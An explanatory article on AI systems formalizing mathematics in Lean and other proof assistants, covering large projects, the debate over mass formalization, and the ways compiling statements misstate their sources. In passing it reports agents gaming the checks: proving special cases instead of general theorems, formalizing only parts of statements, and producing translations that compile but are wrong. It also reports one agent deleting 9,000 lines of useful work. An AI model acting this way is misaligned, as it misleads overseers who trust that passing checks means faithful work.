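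### From the prime number theorem to Fermat's Last Theorem

In a large project, thousands of results depend on earlier ones, unlike benchmark tasks, which are independent. The projects below grew from 25,000 to 16 million lines in about fourteen months. Their makers reported the sizes and times.

| Date | Project | Proof assistant | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2025 | Prime number theorem, strong form | Lean | 25,000 | a few weeks |
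| Jan. 2026 | Much of a topology textbook | Megalodon | 130,000 | 2 weeks |
| Feb. 2026 | 479 textbook pages on analysis | Lean | 154,000 | about 3 weeks |
| March 2026 | Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | Lean | about 200,000, with the 8-dimensional case | 2 weeks |
| April 2026 | The same topology textbook, complete | Isabelle | 85,000 | 24 working days |
| May 2026 | ATLAS, from 26 textbooks | Lean | 500,000 | not given |
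| Sept. 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean | 13 million | 11 days |
| Nov. 2026 | The Stacks Project | Lean | 16 million | not given |

The prime number theorem describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao set its formalization as a challenge in January 2024, according to *Gauss*, a talk by Lichtman and Han (2025) on the agent of that name. Gauss's owner, the start-up Math, Inc., says the agent wrote most of the statements and proofs, while people supplied "targeted human scaffolding" and reviewed the main lemmas. Hales calls the result a "quasi-autoformalization" because people had to guide the agent whenever it got stuck.

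*130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) needed far less equipment. Urban, who also worked on the 2018 translation experiments, used ordinary ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, which cost about $100 for the two weeks. The proof assistant was Megalodon, which few people use. A script sent the agent the same prompt whenever its screen had not changed for a minute, perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 times. The prompt referred to a file of rules, by then in its 14th version. One rule, added after the agent discarded 9,000 lines, was never to throw away useful work. At first the agent sometimes stated a special case instead of the general theorem, and Urban had to tell it to look for such shortcuts. Urban twice ordered it to finish a particular theorem. One of these, the Tietze extension theorem, took about 20 hours and more than 10,000 lines.

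A month later, *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar pace in Lean for textbooks on real and convex analysis. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) describes the Isabelle version of the topology book. The researchers wrote none of the code, but they revised the instructions eight times and sometimes corrected the agents. The agents outlined each new proof with `sorry` in place of the proof of every step, then ran Sledgehammer on all the gaps at once. They proved all 806 results, 611 of which were helper lemmas.

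A human team was already formalizing Viazovska's proof of sphere packing in 8 dimensions. According to Scientific American, the team had split the proof into small tasks that volunteers could claim online, and expected to need another six months. Math, Inc.'s system Gauss completed that case, building on the team's work. Math, Inc. (2026) reported that Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks with only the original paper as input, looking up other literature when needed. According to Hales, this first produced about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000.

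For Meta's ATLAS, Rammal, Patel and colleagues used thousands of agents to produce more than 45,000 definitions, theorems and other Lean declarations (*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, 2026). Hales says these cover a large part of the 26 books. Jana and colleagues note that the ATLAS team still considered human involvement essential.

On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The first attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab and collaborators (DAPLab, 2026). The platform keeps a shared map of the statements and their dependencies, so an agent can see what to prove next and what it can reuse. The run used about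 six billion output tokens (words or parts of words) from an unreleased model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and otherwise commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The AI agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, and so caught several false ones early. They greatly overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they planned one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, a major component of the proof, and they finished it that evening. They built on human work, adapting 106 files from two earlier projects and following a published account of Wiles's proof. They proved several of the deep theorems only in the special cases that the argument needs.

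AI systems also formalize new proofs of their own. Hales notes that OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, and published a Lean version of the proof at the same time. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. That proof consists of millions of lines of Lean, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's short outline in ordinary language makes no sense to experts. The proof then has to be translated from Lean into mathematics that people can follow.

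### Should mathematicians formalize everything now?

On September 8, 2026, Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which aims, in words quoted by Hales, to translate "all known math into formal code". Lichtman invites people to imagine the next trillion lines, while Mathlib has 2.5 million lines. Asher (2026) supports the project in *Formalize everything, now!*, arguing that the technology now works, and hopes for a single library in which anyone can search and check the whole literature. Before the recent successes, *The Infinity Project*, from the American think tank IFP, had already proposed a $112.5 million programme of large-scale formalization.

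*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) argues for starting with textbooks, because formalizing research papers directly tends to produce definitions that suit only one theorem. It estimates that 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks would provide the definitions and tools needed to state most modern research theorems. At ATLAS's average of about 19,000 lines per book, they would take about 20 to 200 million lines.

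In October, seven prominent Lean users responded to such calls in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They want to see nearly all of mathematics formalized and expect AI to do much of the work, but they object to doing it as fast as possible. They argue that a formal proof of a theorem that was never seriously in doubt is valuable only if people use it to do more mathematics. Their main example is sphere packing, where the original team tried to clean up the code from Math, Inc., found this more trouble than it was worth, and went back to writing its own version of the 8-dimensional proof, with plenty of help from AI. The seven expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value either. They consider a "lousy formalization" worse than none because a rushed effort could waste millions of dollars and discourage people from doing the work properly.

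In the Isabelle topology project, the agent defined topological spaces in a way that does not work with Isabelle's existing topology library. Its proof of Urysohn's metrization theorem takes 1,196 lines, whereas two people who used the existing definitions needed 275. Anyone who wants to combine the new results with the library must first relate the two sets of definitions. Jana and colleagues also cite an expert review of Claude's formalization work that found it good at repairing proofs but poor at designing definitions.

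The argument is weaker for results in doubt. Lee points out that formalizing a proof can reveal where it fails, which is useful even if nobody reads the code again. Avigad and colleagues accept that formalization was useful for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, where the written proof is mostly incomprehensible and the Lean version gave people confidence in the result. They also criticize OpenAI's larger October release because its written and formal versions often diverge.

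Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, told Anthropic that AI-written formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon". But The Next Web, in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, reported his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof, and he is continuing with a more modern one. These views are compatible, since agents can build on code that no mathematician would want to use.

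Alonso (2026) reviews the warning in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* and lists several more careful projects. One is the Annals Challenge, which aims to state the theorems of a leading journal in Lean without proving them. Another is Tau Ceti, which *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) describes as a collaborative effort to build a coherent library for basic mathematics.

Companies have continued with very large projects. On November 4, the start-up Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, an algebraic geometry reference work of about 7,500 pages. Axiom also lists the classification of finite simple groups among its formalizations. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents the Stacks version as a library for others to build on and links every Lean declaration to the passage it comes from. The library addresses the objection about unused code more directly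 than the Fermat proof did, but its value will depend on whether mathematicians adopt its definitions.

Liehr and colleagues distinguish checking a single result from building a library. Their November 20 guide is mainly for mathematicians who want to verify theorems they care about and don't plan to contribute the code to Mathlib.

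## How can a statement pass the checker and still say the wrong thing?

A mistranslated statement that compiles can be stronger than its source, weaker, empty, or about a different object. These differences matter most when someone tries to prove the statement. If it is false, every attempt will fail, which may lead someone to the mistake, but a proof of a weak or empty statement can be mistaken for a proof of the original.

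### Claiming too much

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, has a deliberately faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, equivalent to this one:

```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ x y z : ℕ, x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

Suppose someone formalizes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that if a natural number n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ for any natural numbers x, y and z. This claim is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The actual theorem concerns only positive integers. Lean still compiles the false statement, even though it can't be proved.

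The extreme value theorem can go wrong in a similar way. It says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.) Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three translations, all of which compile:

```lean
-- A. faithful
theorem evt_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
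    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry

-- B. "nonempty" is missing
theorem evt_B {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry

-- C. the quantifiers have changed places
theorem evt_C {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
```

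Version A assumes that K is nonempty and concludes that K contains a point x where f is at least as large as at every other point of K. Version B has the same conclusion but drops the assumption. B is false because the empty set is compact and contains no points. Yet B follows the English more literally, since the English sentence leaves out "nonempty", which mathematicians take for granted.

Dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, because the theorem then covers more cases, and adding one makes it weaker. The two are easy to mix up. For example, the lecture slides *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) list extra hypotheses under "too strong".

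### Claiming too little, or nothing

Version C says that for every y in K there is an x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x). Because x may depend on y, choosing x = y proves the statement without using continuity or compactness. Mohammad and Sheikh consider this the most likely failure in practice, because the statement remains provable.

A formal statement can also be too weak without being vacuous. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) describes a lemma about the dimensions of vector spaces, which its Lean version expressed with Mathlib's function `finrank`. This function assigns dimension 0 to every infinite-dimensional space, so the formal lemma established nothing about such spaces, although the written lemma covered them. A test for contradictory hypotheses would not have caught the mistake, because finite-dimensional spaces satisfy all the hypotheses. The project now compares dimensions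 as cardinal numbers, which distinguish infinite sizes from 0.

Allowing zero by mistake made the Fermat statement too strong, because the theorem has to hold for all numbers. The same mistake can make a statement too weak when it only claims that some number works. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) reports an example in a faulty Lean version of a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The conjecture says that any finite set of a certain kind can be extended to a "perfect difference set modulo v" for some number v. The Lean version accidentally allowed v = 0, which added another way for the statement to be true.

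A vacuous statement claims nothing at all. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, include a problem about n distinct positive integers a₁, …, aₙ whose translation expresses "distinct" like this:

```lean
(a_unique : ∀ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ∀ j ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, i ≠ j ∧ a i ≠ a j)
```

In words, for all i and j from 1 to n, i differs from j and aᵢ differs from aⱼ. But i and j can both be 1, and 1 does not differ from itself. No list of numbers meets this condition, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion from it, even a false one. The translation should have used → in place of ∧, to mean "if i differs from j, then aᵢ differs from aⱼ".

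A condition can also be empty because it always holds. A textbook exercise in complex analysis concerns an analytic function g on a region Z of the complex plane. It says that g has a logarithm if and only if g is never zero and turns every loop in Z into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an agent translate this exercise, and the condition on loops became:

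```lean
∀ x : Z, ∀ γ : Path x x,
  ∃ γ₀ : Path (g x) (g x), Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
```

In words, for every point x of Z and every loop γ at x, there is some loop γ₀ at g(x) that can be shrunk to a point. The requirement on γ₀ doesn't involve γ, and the constant loop at g(x) always meets it, so the condition always holds. A second mistake is that the paths run through the whole complex plane, where every loop can be shrunk to a point, so the condition would always hold even if it used γ.

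The effect on the theorem depends on where the empty condition appears. The exercise is an "if and only if" statement, so the formal version now implies that every g without zeros has a logarithm. This is false for g(z) = z on the plane without 0, because g maps a loop around 0 to a loop around 0. If the exercise had been only the other direction, that a function with a logarithm meets both conditions, the same mistake would have produced a true theorem with half its content missing.

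### What a proof tells the reader

| The formal statement is | Example | Can a proof follow? | What the proof then shows about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| too strong and false | Fermat's theorem with zero allowed | no | – |
| too strong but true | a sharper bound than the source gives | yes | the source is true as well |
| too weak | the dimension lemma | yes | only part of the source is true |
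| vacuous | the "distinct" integers | yes, often in one line | nothing |
| about another object | an invented definition | sometimes | nothing |

A false statement can pass the checker only if an axiom is false or the checker has a fault. Finding a proof is therefore real evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, but not against mistakes that leave it true. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups rests on thousands of lines of definitions that Buzzard has not heard of anyone checking carefully. He calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

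An unexpectedly easy proof, however, can be a sign that the formal statement is wrong. Version C of the extreme value theorem follows in one step, while the real theorem needs a compactness argument.

For disproofs, the danger is instead a formal statement that is too strong. Refuting one, such as the Fermat statement above, doesn't show that the source is false, but refuting a statement that is too weak does. False statements also do harm as assumptions, because a theorem that assumes one is vacuous.

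### Where the errors come from

**Default values.** In ordinary mathematics, 1/0 has no value. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib supplies one by convention. Users call these "junk values":

| Expression | Value in Lean |
|---|---|
| 3 − 5, as natural numbers | 0 |
| 1/0 | 0 |
| the real square root of −4 | 0 |
| the derivative of a function at a point where it has none | 0 |
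| the integral of a function that is not integrable | 0 |
| the inverse of a matrix that has none | the zero matrix |

The last convention spoiled another translation by Zhang and colleagues' agent. The source says that if a nonempty set G of n × n matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. Slightly condensed, the translation reads:

```lean
theorem one_mem {n : ℕ} (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
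    (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) : 1 ∈ G := by sorry
```

This translation follows the source sentence almost word for word. But if G contains only the zero matrix, it meets every hypothesis without containing the identity, because zero times zero is zero and Lean also gives zero as the inverse of zero. The translation leaves out the source's unstated assumption that the matrices have inverses. Three people graded the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

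The convention exists for convenience. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) recalls that division in earlier versions of Lean required a proof that the denominator was not zero, so every fraction carried a proof with it and expressions were awkward to rewrite. The paper also points out that default values can mislead a reader only in the statement of a theorem, because the kernel checks every step of a proof with the actual definitions. A theorem that mentions only addition, powers and inequality is therefore safe from this problem, even if its proof uses division throughout.

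*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that a denominator that can be zero may make a goal trivial or a false claim provable. But default values do not always cause errors. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) accepts natural-number subtraction if the problem's conditions ensure that the result is never cut off at 0. It recommends substituting values the author probably did not have in mind, such as 0, 1 or a point outside a function's domain, and checking whether the formal statement still agrees with the problem. Ma gives an example with derivatives. Let H be the function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 from 0 onwards. Lean can prove `deriv H 0 = 0`, which looks like a claim that H has slope 0 at 0, but H jumps there and has no slope. `HasDerivAt H 0 0` means that the derivative exists and is 0, so it is false.

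**Hidden types and instances.** Mathematicians write "the group G" and leave the reader to work out the operation. Lean works it out too, by searching for an instance, which is a registered structure for the given type. Claude Opus 5.5 ran into trouble with this when Zhang and colleagues gave it a theorem that counts the different abelian groups with n elements, meaning groups in which the order of multiplication makes no difference. The count is a product of partition numbers, one for each exponent in the prime factorization of n. (The partition number of k is the number of ways to write k as a sum of positive integers.) Opus considered group structures on Lean's type `Fin n`, which consists of the numbers from 0 to n − 1, and counted two as the same if they were isomorphic. The important part of such a comparison is:

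```lean
Nonempty (Fin n ≃* Fin n)
```

The line means that some one-to-one matching between `Fin n` and `Fin n` preserves multiplication, but it doesn't specify which multiplication. Lean used the default for `Fin n`, multiplication modulo n, on both sides instead of the two group operations being compared. Matching every element with itself then always works, so all groups count as the same and the total is 1. For n = 4, the product of partition numbers is 2, since there are two abelian groups with four elements, so the statement becomes 2 = 1. Naming both operations would have avoided this.

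A translator can also choose the wrong kind of structure. Mohammad and Sheikh discuss a translation of the fact that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. That is, if a map between groups respects the operation and sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same element. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. This makes the statement false, though Mohammad and Sheikh treat it as a change of convention that leaves the statement's consequences intact. A counterexample is the map from pairs of natural numbers to their sum, (a, b) ↦ a + b, which sends only (0, 0) to 0 but sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

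A name in a formal statement can refer to the wrong thing. Ma shows a formula that uses `pi` instead of `Real.pi`, Mathlib's name for the constant π. Lean can treat `pi` as a variable, in which case the theorem applies to every number, not only π.

**Unstated conventions.** Textbook writers rarely state that a set is nonempty, that a denominator is not zero, or that a ≤ b in the interval [a, b]. The agent in Zhang and colleagues' study left out a ≤ b in one exercise, and the resulting statement was false for b < a. The term "matrix group" appears undefined in two of the textbook's exercises.

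**Invented definitions.** A model that can't find a notion in Mathlib may write its own. In the worst case, the definition is a placeholder:

```lean
def IsKnotted (γ : ℝ → ℝ × ℝ × ℝ) : Prop := True

theorem every_curve_is_knotted (γ : ℝ → ℝ × ℝ × ℝ) : IsKnotted γ := trivial
```

The definition counts every curve in space as knotted, even a straight line, and the theorem has a one-word proof. The proof contains no `sorry`, and `#print axioms` lists nothing suspicious. Zhang and colleagues found placeholders like this, with `True` in place of a real condition, among the mistakes made by the translation systems they tested.

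### The 28 categories of FormalRx

Wang and colleagues' FormalRx sorts translation errors into much finer categories. The team reviewed about 2,000 mismatched pairs of informal and formal statements by hand and refined the categories until new examples rarely required a new one.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Logic (3) | quantifier too strong; quantifier too weak; wrong connective, such as "and" for "implies" |
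| Objects (7) | wrong type, function, operator, exponent, constant, index or order relation |
| Concepts (5) | infinity; a bound in place of a maximum or minimum; size of a set; integration confused with differentiation; geometry |
| Variables and ranges (6) | positivity; other bounds; domain; other limits on a variable; shifted range; otherwise wrong range |
| Parts of the statement (5) | missing, redundant or incorrect hypothesis; wrong conclusion; faulty helper definition |
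| Lean's own rules (2) | truncation, such as 3 − 5 = 0; misplaced or missing brackets |

An error may fit several categories, so FormalRx gives priority to those that describe the specific mistake over those that identify its location. If a translation's conclusion uses "implies" where the source uses "if and only if", the error counts as a wrong connective, not as a wrong conclusion. The categories for parts of the statement cover the remaining errors. Wang and colleagues expect that unusual errors may still not fit well, and that the scheme would need changes for other proof assistants.

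The categories group errors by the type of mistake, so errors in the same category can have very different consequences. One problem is to count the subsets of {1, …, 100} that contain no two consecutive numbers. Its translation wrongly uses `Finset.range 100`, which runs from 0 to 99, but the number of subsets is the same. In another problem, a sum over j from 0 to k should equal 4ᵏ. The translation ends the range one step early and omits the last term, so for k = 0 the statement becomes 0 = 1.

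Wang and colleagues used the taxonomy to train a small model, FormalRx-8B. They had Claude Sonnet 4 insert errors of each kind into correct Lean statements and kept only the results that still compiled and passed a check of their labels. The number of errors in each category therefore does not show which ones translators make most often. On a test set made the same way, the model scored 0.88 out of 1 for detecting errors and 0.71 for naming the category. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without special training, detected errors equally well but scored only 0.48 for naming them. On a separate set of naturally occurring errors, FormalRx-8B's detection score fell to 0.60, below GPT-5-mini's 0.74, so training on artificial errors carried over poorly to natural ones.

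### When the source itself has several meanings

A statement can only be faithful to a particular reading of its source, and some sources allow more than one. Ma illustrates this with the word "integral", which can refer to:

- the Riemann integral on a closed interval, which divides the area under a curve into vertical strips
- the Lebesgue integral, which groups points by the height of the curve
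- the integral from a to b, which changes sign when a and b change places
- the integral over a set, such as [a, b] or (a, b]
- the function of x that one gets by integrating from a to x
- an antiderivative, meaning a function F whose derivative is f

Mathlib has no object called "the indefinite integral", so a translator has to choose between the last two. Often several choices give the same answer, but not for the integral of sin x / x from 1 to infinity:

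```lean
-- the integral from 1 to b approaches a limit as b grows: true
∃ total : ℝ, Filter.Tendsto
    (fun b : ℝ => ∫ t in (1:ℝ)..b, Real.sin t / t) Filter.atTop (nhds total)

-- the function is Lebesgue integrable from 1 to infinity: false
MeasureTheory.IntegrableOn (fun t : ℝ => Real.sin t / t) (Set.Ici 1)
```

The curve swings above and below zero, and the areas cancel enough for the running total to approach a limit of about 0.62. The Lebesgue integral does not exist, because the areas have no finite sum when all of them are counted as positive. A calculus textbook probably means the limit, and a text on measure theory probably means the Lebesgue integral. If a translator writes the integral over the whole half-line in Mathlib's usual notation, it takes the default value of 0, and Lean can prove that the integral equals 0.

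Some source statements are themselves wrong. Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four textbooks and marked 18 as false, undefined or missing necessary context. One requires the space X to be Hausdorff (a condition that keeps distinct points apart) when the argument needs Y to be. Two others, on the compactness of a product of spaces, fail if one of the spaces is empty. GPT-6 Astra translated these two as written, while Claude Opus 5.5 added the missing condition. Both policies are defensible, since a literal translation helps people find mistakes in a text and a repaired one helps them use the theorem, but the reader needs to know which policy the translator followed.

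*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean, distinguishes errors in the translation, sources that leave something unspecified, and errors in the source. It considers each kind harder to fix than the one before for someone who knows Lean but not the subject. Even an expert may not always be able to settle the matter. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives a definition that makes sense only if a certain equation has no solutions for some value of n, and determining whether that is true can itself be a hard problem. Attempts at translation can also improve the source. Mathematicians refined Erdős Problem 978 itself after several people had tried to formalize it.

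## How often is a translated statement wrong?

Published error rates for statements that compile range from about 1 percent to more than 60 percent, partly because translators have improved quickly. The rest of the spread comes from differences in what researchers count as an error and who does the counting.

### 227 textbook statements

*Beyond Compilation* has the most detailed measurement. Zhang and colleagues tested eight translation systems on 227 statements from four university textbooks. Seven had a single attempt without tools. The eighth was an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which could run Lean, look up names in Mathlib, search the web and get a draft from Herald, a smaller model trained to translate English into Lean.

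Zhang and colleagues had no reference translations, so they relied on two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both judges gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. In one audit of this rule, three people graded 59 translations by Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, and the rule agreed with the majority on 54 of them. The rule was more reliable when it accepted a translation than when it rejected one. Across all the audits, people confirmed 111 of 116 acceptances but considered 16 of 74 rejected translations faithful.

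Of the agent's translations of the 227 statements, 198 (87.2 percent) compiled, and 131 (57.7 percent) also passed the rule. Three people examined the 67 that compiled but failed the rule, and confirmed 54 as translation errors by majority vote. After adding the few errors that the rule missed, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 30 percent of the agent's compiling translations were unfaithful, compared with 11 percent of Aristotle's.

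Only AI models audited the other seven systems. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted their rejected translations into real errors, mistakes by the judges and faults in the source, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the sorting. On 69 rejections that people had already graded, this AI review found 47 of the 57 real errors.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Errors found | Errors as a share of what compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
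| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 | 27% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 44 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1 | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 | 13% |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 23 | 47% |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 32 | 68% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 11 | 25% |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 14 | 58% |

The last column matters most when deciding whether to trust a statement that compiles. More than half of Kimina-Prover's compiling translations were wrong, even though the gap between its compiling and accepted translations was only 6.5 points, far smaller than the agent's. The gap was small because so few of its translations compiled.

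The human verdicts are uncertain too. One reviewer considered 22 of the agent's 67 rejected translations faithful, while another considered only 8 of 62 faithful. Any two reviewers agreed on about 70 to 75 percent of the 69 rejections used to test the AI review. Lean checks later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations.

### Newer models, same judge

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, again with a single attempt and no tools. Astra's translations compiled for 214 statements and Opus's for 218. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 189 from each model, or 83.3 percent of all the statements. It had accepted 20.7 percent of its own one-attempt translations.

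That left 54 rejections, and the AI review classified only 4 of them as translation errors, 1 by Astra and 3 by Opus. It attributed 32 to the judge, 11 to faulty source statements and 7 to both. In one case the two models had written identical text, and GPT-5.2 gave one copy 10 points and the other 2. In nine pairs, GPT-5.2 graded the two translations differently even though Lean proved them equivalent.

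Four errors among 432 compiling translations is less than 1 percent, but this is a lower bound because nobody reviewed the 378 that GPT-5.2 accepted. In the earlier audits, people disagreed with 5 of 116 acceptances. At that rate, the 378 would contain about 16 more errors. The true number may well be smaller, since a model that makes fewer errors should also have fewer among its accepted translations.

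There are other reasons for caution. Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage of the review, so it was partly checking its own work. The textbooks are public, and both models may have seen them in training. None of the statements comes from research mathematics, where more of the definitions are likely to be missing from Mathlib.

### Why better translators need better judges

GPT-5.2 rejected faithful translations about as often as before, but the newer models produced far fewer unfaithful ones. A larger share of its rejections were therefore wrong, even though it had not become a worse judge. Medical screening has the same problem with rare diseases, where most positive results can be false alarms even if the test is fairly accurate.

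Suppose that a fraction *e* of a system's compiling translations are unfaithful. The judge wrongly accepts a fraction *m* of these, and wrongly rejects a fraction *f* of the faithful ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then:

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

Zhang and colleagues work out two cases in which the judge is wrong 10 percent of the time in both directions, so that m = f = 0.1. For 1,000 compiling translations, the numbers are:

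| | 30% are wrong | 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful translations | 300 | 10 |
| Unfaithful and rejected | 270 | 9 |
| Faithful translations | 700 | 990 |
| Faithful but rejected | 70 | 99 |
| All rejections | 340 | 108 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 79% | 8% |

Rechecking the rejected translations turns up a real error in about four out of five from the weaker translator, but in only 9 of 108 from the stronger one. The stronger translator also has one error among its accepted translations.

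The judge's rejection rate also becomes a poor estimate of the error rate as translations improve. It rejects 34 percent of the weaker system's translations, which is close to the true error rate of 30 percent. But it rejects 10.8 percent of the stronger system's, almost eleven times the true rate. Even if every translation were faithful, this judge would reject about 10 percent of them. When only 1 percent of translations are wrong, it would have to reject no more than 0.9 percent of the faithful ones for half of its rejections to be real errors. It could still rank systems correctly if it makes mistakes at the same rates for all of them.

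Zhang and colleagues tried several simple ways to remove the false alarms from the 54 rejections. When they kept only the translations that a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also rejected, all 4 real errors remained, but so did 29 of the false alarms, and the share of real errors rose only from 7 to 12 percent. When GPT-5.2 graded each translation five more times, most of the false alarms remained, and it accepted 2 of the real errors in a majority of the new grades. Adding Mathlib's definitions to GPT-5.2's prompt made almost no difference.

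### What compiler feedback adds

To see where the agent's errors came from, Zhang and colleagues ran it on all 227 statements with every combination of its three tools. The table gives each tool's average effect in percentage points. "Accepted" again means accepted by both LLM judges.

| Tool | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from Lean | +49.3 | +27.2 | +22.1 |
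| Search | +9.7 | +8.5 | +1.2 |
| Draft from Herald | +4.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |

Feedback from Lean was by far the most useful tool, but it also produced most of the errors. Without any tools, 54 translations compiled, and the judges rejected 9 of them for getting the meaning wrong. With feedback alone, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76, so nearly half of the additional translations that compiled were wrong. Only 8 statements lost an accepted translation when feedback was added, while 90 gained one. Feedback mostly helped the agent produce translations that compiled, whether or not they kept the statement's meaning.

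The agent's design probably contributed. A run ended as soon as Lean reported success, and although the prompt asked the agent to check the meaning first, nothing forced it to. With feedback available, the judges accepted 83 percent of translations from runs of one or two steps, but only 11 percent from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Difficult statements also take more steps, so this doesn't prove that repeated repairs damage the meaning.

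A smaller experiment separates errors of form from errors of meaning. Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, had DeepSeek V4-Pro translate 186 exercises from the corrected version of ProofNet. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each translation with a reference translation. If a translation did not compile, Opus judged whether it would have the right meaning once repaired.

| Result | One attempt | With up to three retries |
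|---|---|---|
| Compiles, right meaning | 95 | 131 |
| Compiles, wrong meaning | 16 | 10 |
| Does not compile, right meaning | 61 | 41 |
| Does not compile, wrong meaning | 14 | 4 |

The first column contains 61 translations that had the right meaning but that Lean rejected, often because the model used a library name that does not exist. The model fixed 23 of these when it retried with Lean's error messages.

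With the retry method, the number of translations that compiled but had the wrong meaning fell only from 16 to 10. The method corrected 14 of the original 16 but made 8 new errors, including 3 on exercises that the single attempt had translated correctly. Lean's error messages are unlikely to explain the 14 corrections, because a translation that compiles produces none. Dai and colleagues also tested a method that uses no error messages and keeps the first of four fresh attempts that compiles. It corrected 11 of the 16. Much of the change in which translations were wrong may therefore be chance variation in what the model writes or in how Opus judges it.

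Among translations that compiled, the share with the wrong meaning fell from 14 to 7 percent in Dai and colleagues' experiment, but the share that the judges rejected rose from 17 to 37 percent for the GPT-5.2 agent. The two experiments used different models, exercises and judges, and the agent could take up to 24 steps instead of three retries, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the opposite results.

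### Libraries written by agents

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) audited three Lean libraries that agents had written from textbooks. The first was their own library, OpenMath, based on a book about numerical methods for differential equations, a subject almost absent from Mathlib. The second came from M2F, the analysis project described earlier. The third came from RepoProver, whose agents formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics.

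DeepSeek V4-Pro judged whether each Lean statement implied its written source and whether the source implied the Lean statement. A Lean statement stronger than its source was acceptable, but one that did not imply its source counted as divergent.

| Library | Items judged | Divergent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | 95 | 42% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 25% |
| RepoProver | 1,438 | 18% |

In the cases that Meek and colleagues examined by hand, the agents most often formalized only part of a multi-part statement. They also added hypotheses or proved only special cases of a general result. For example, one theorem about n × n matrices of any size became seven theorems, one for each n from 1 to 7.

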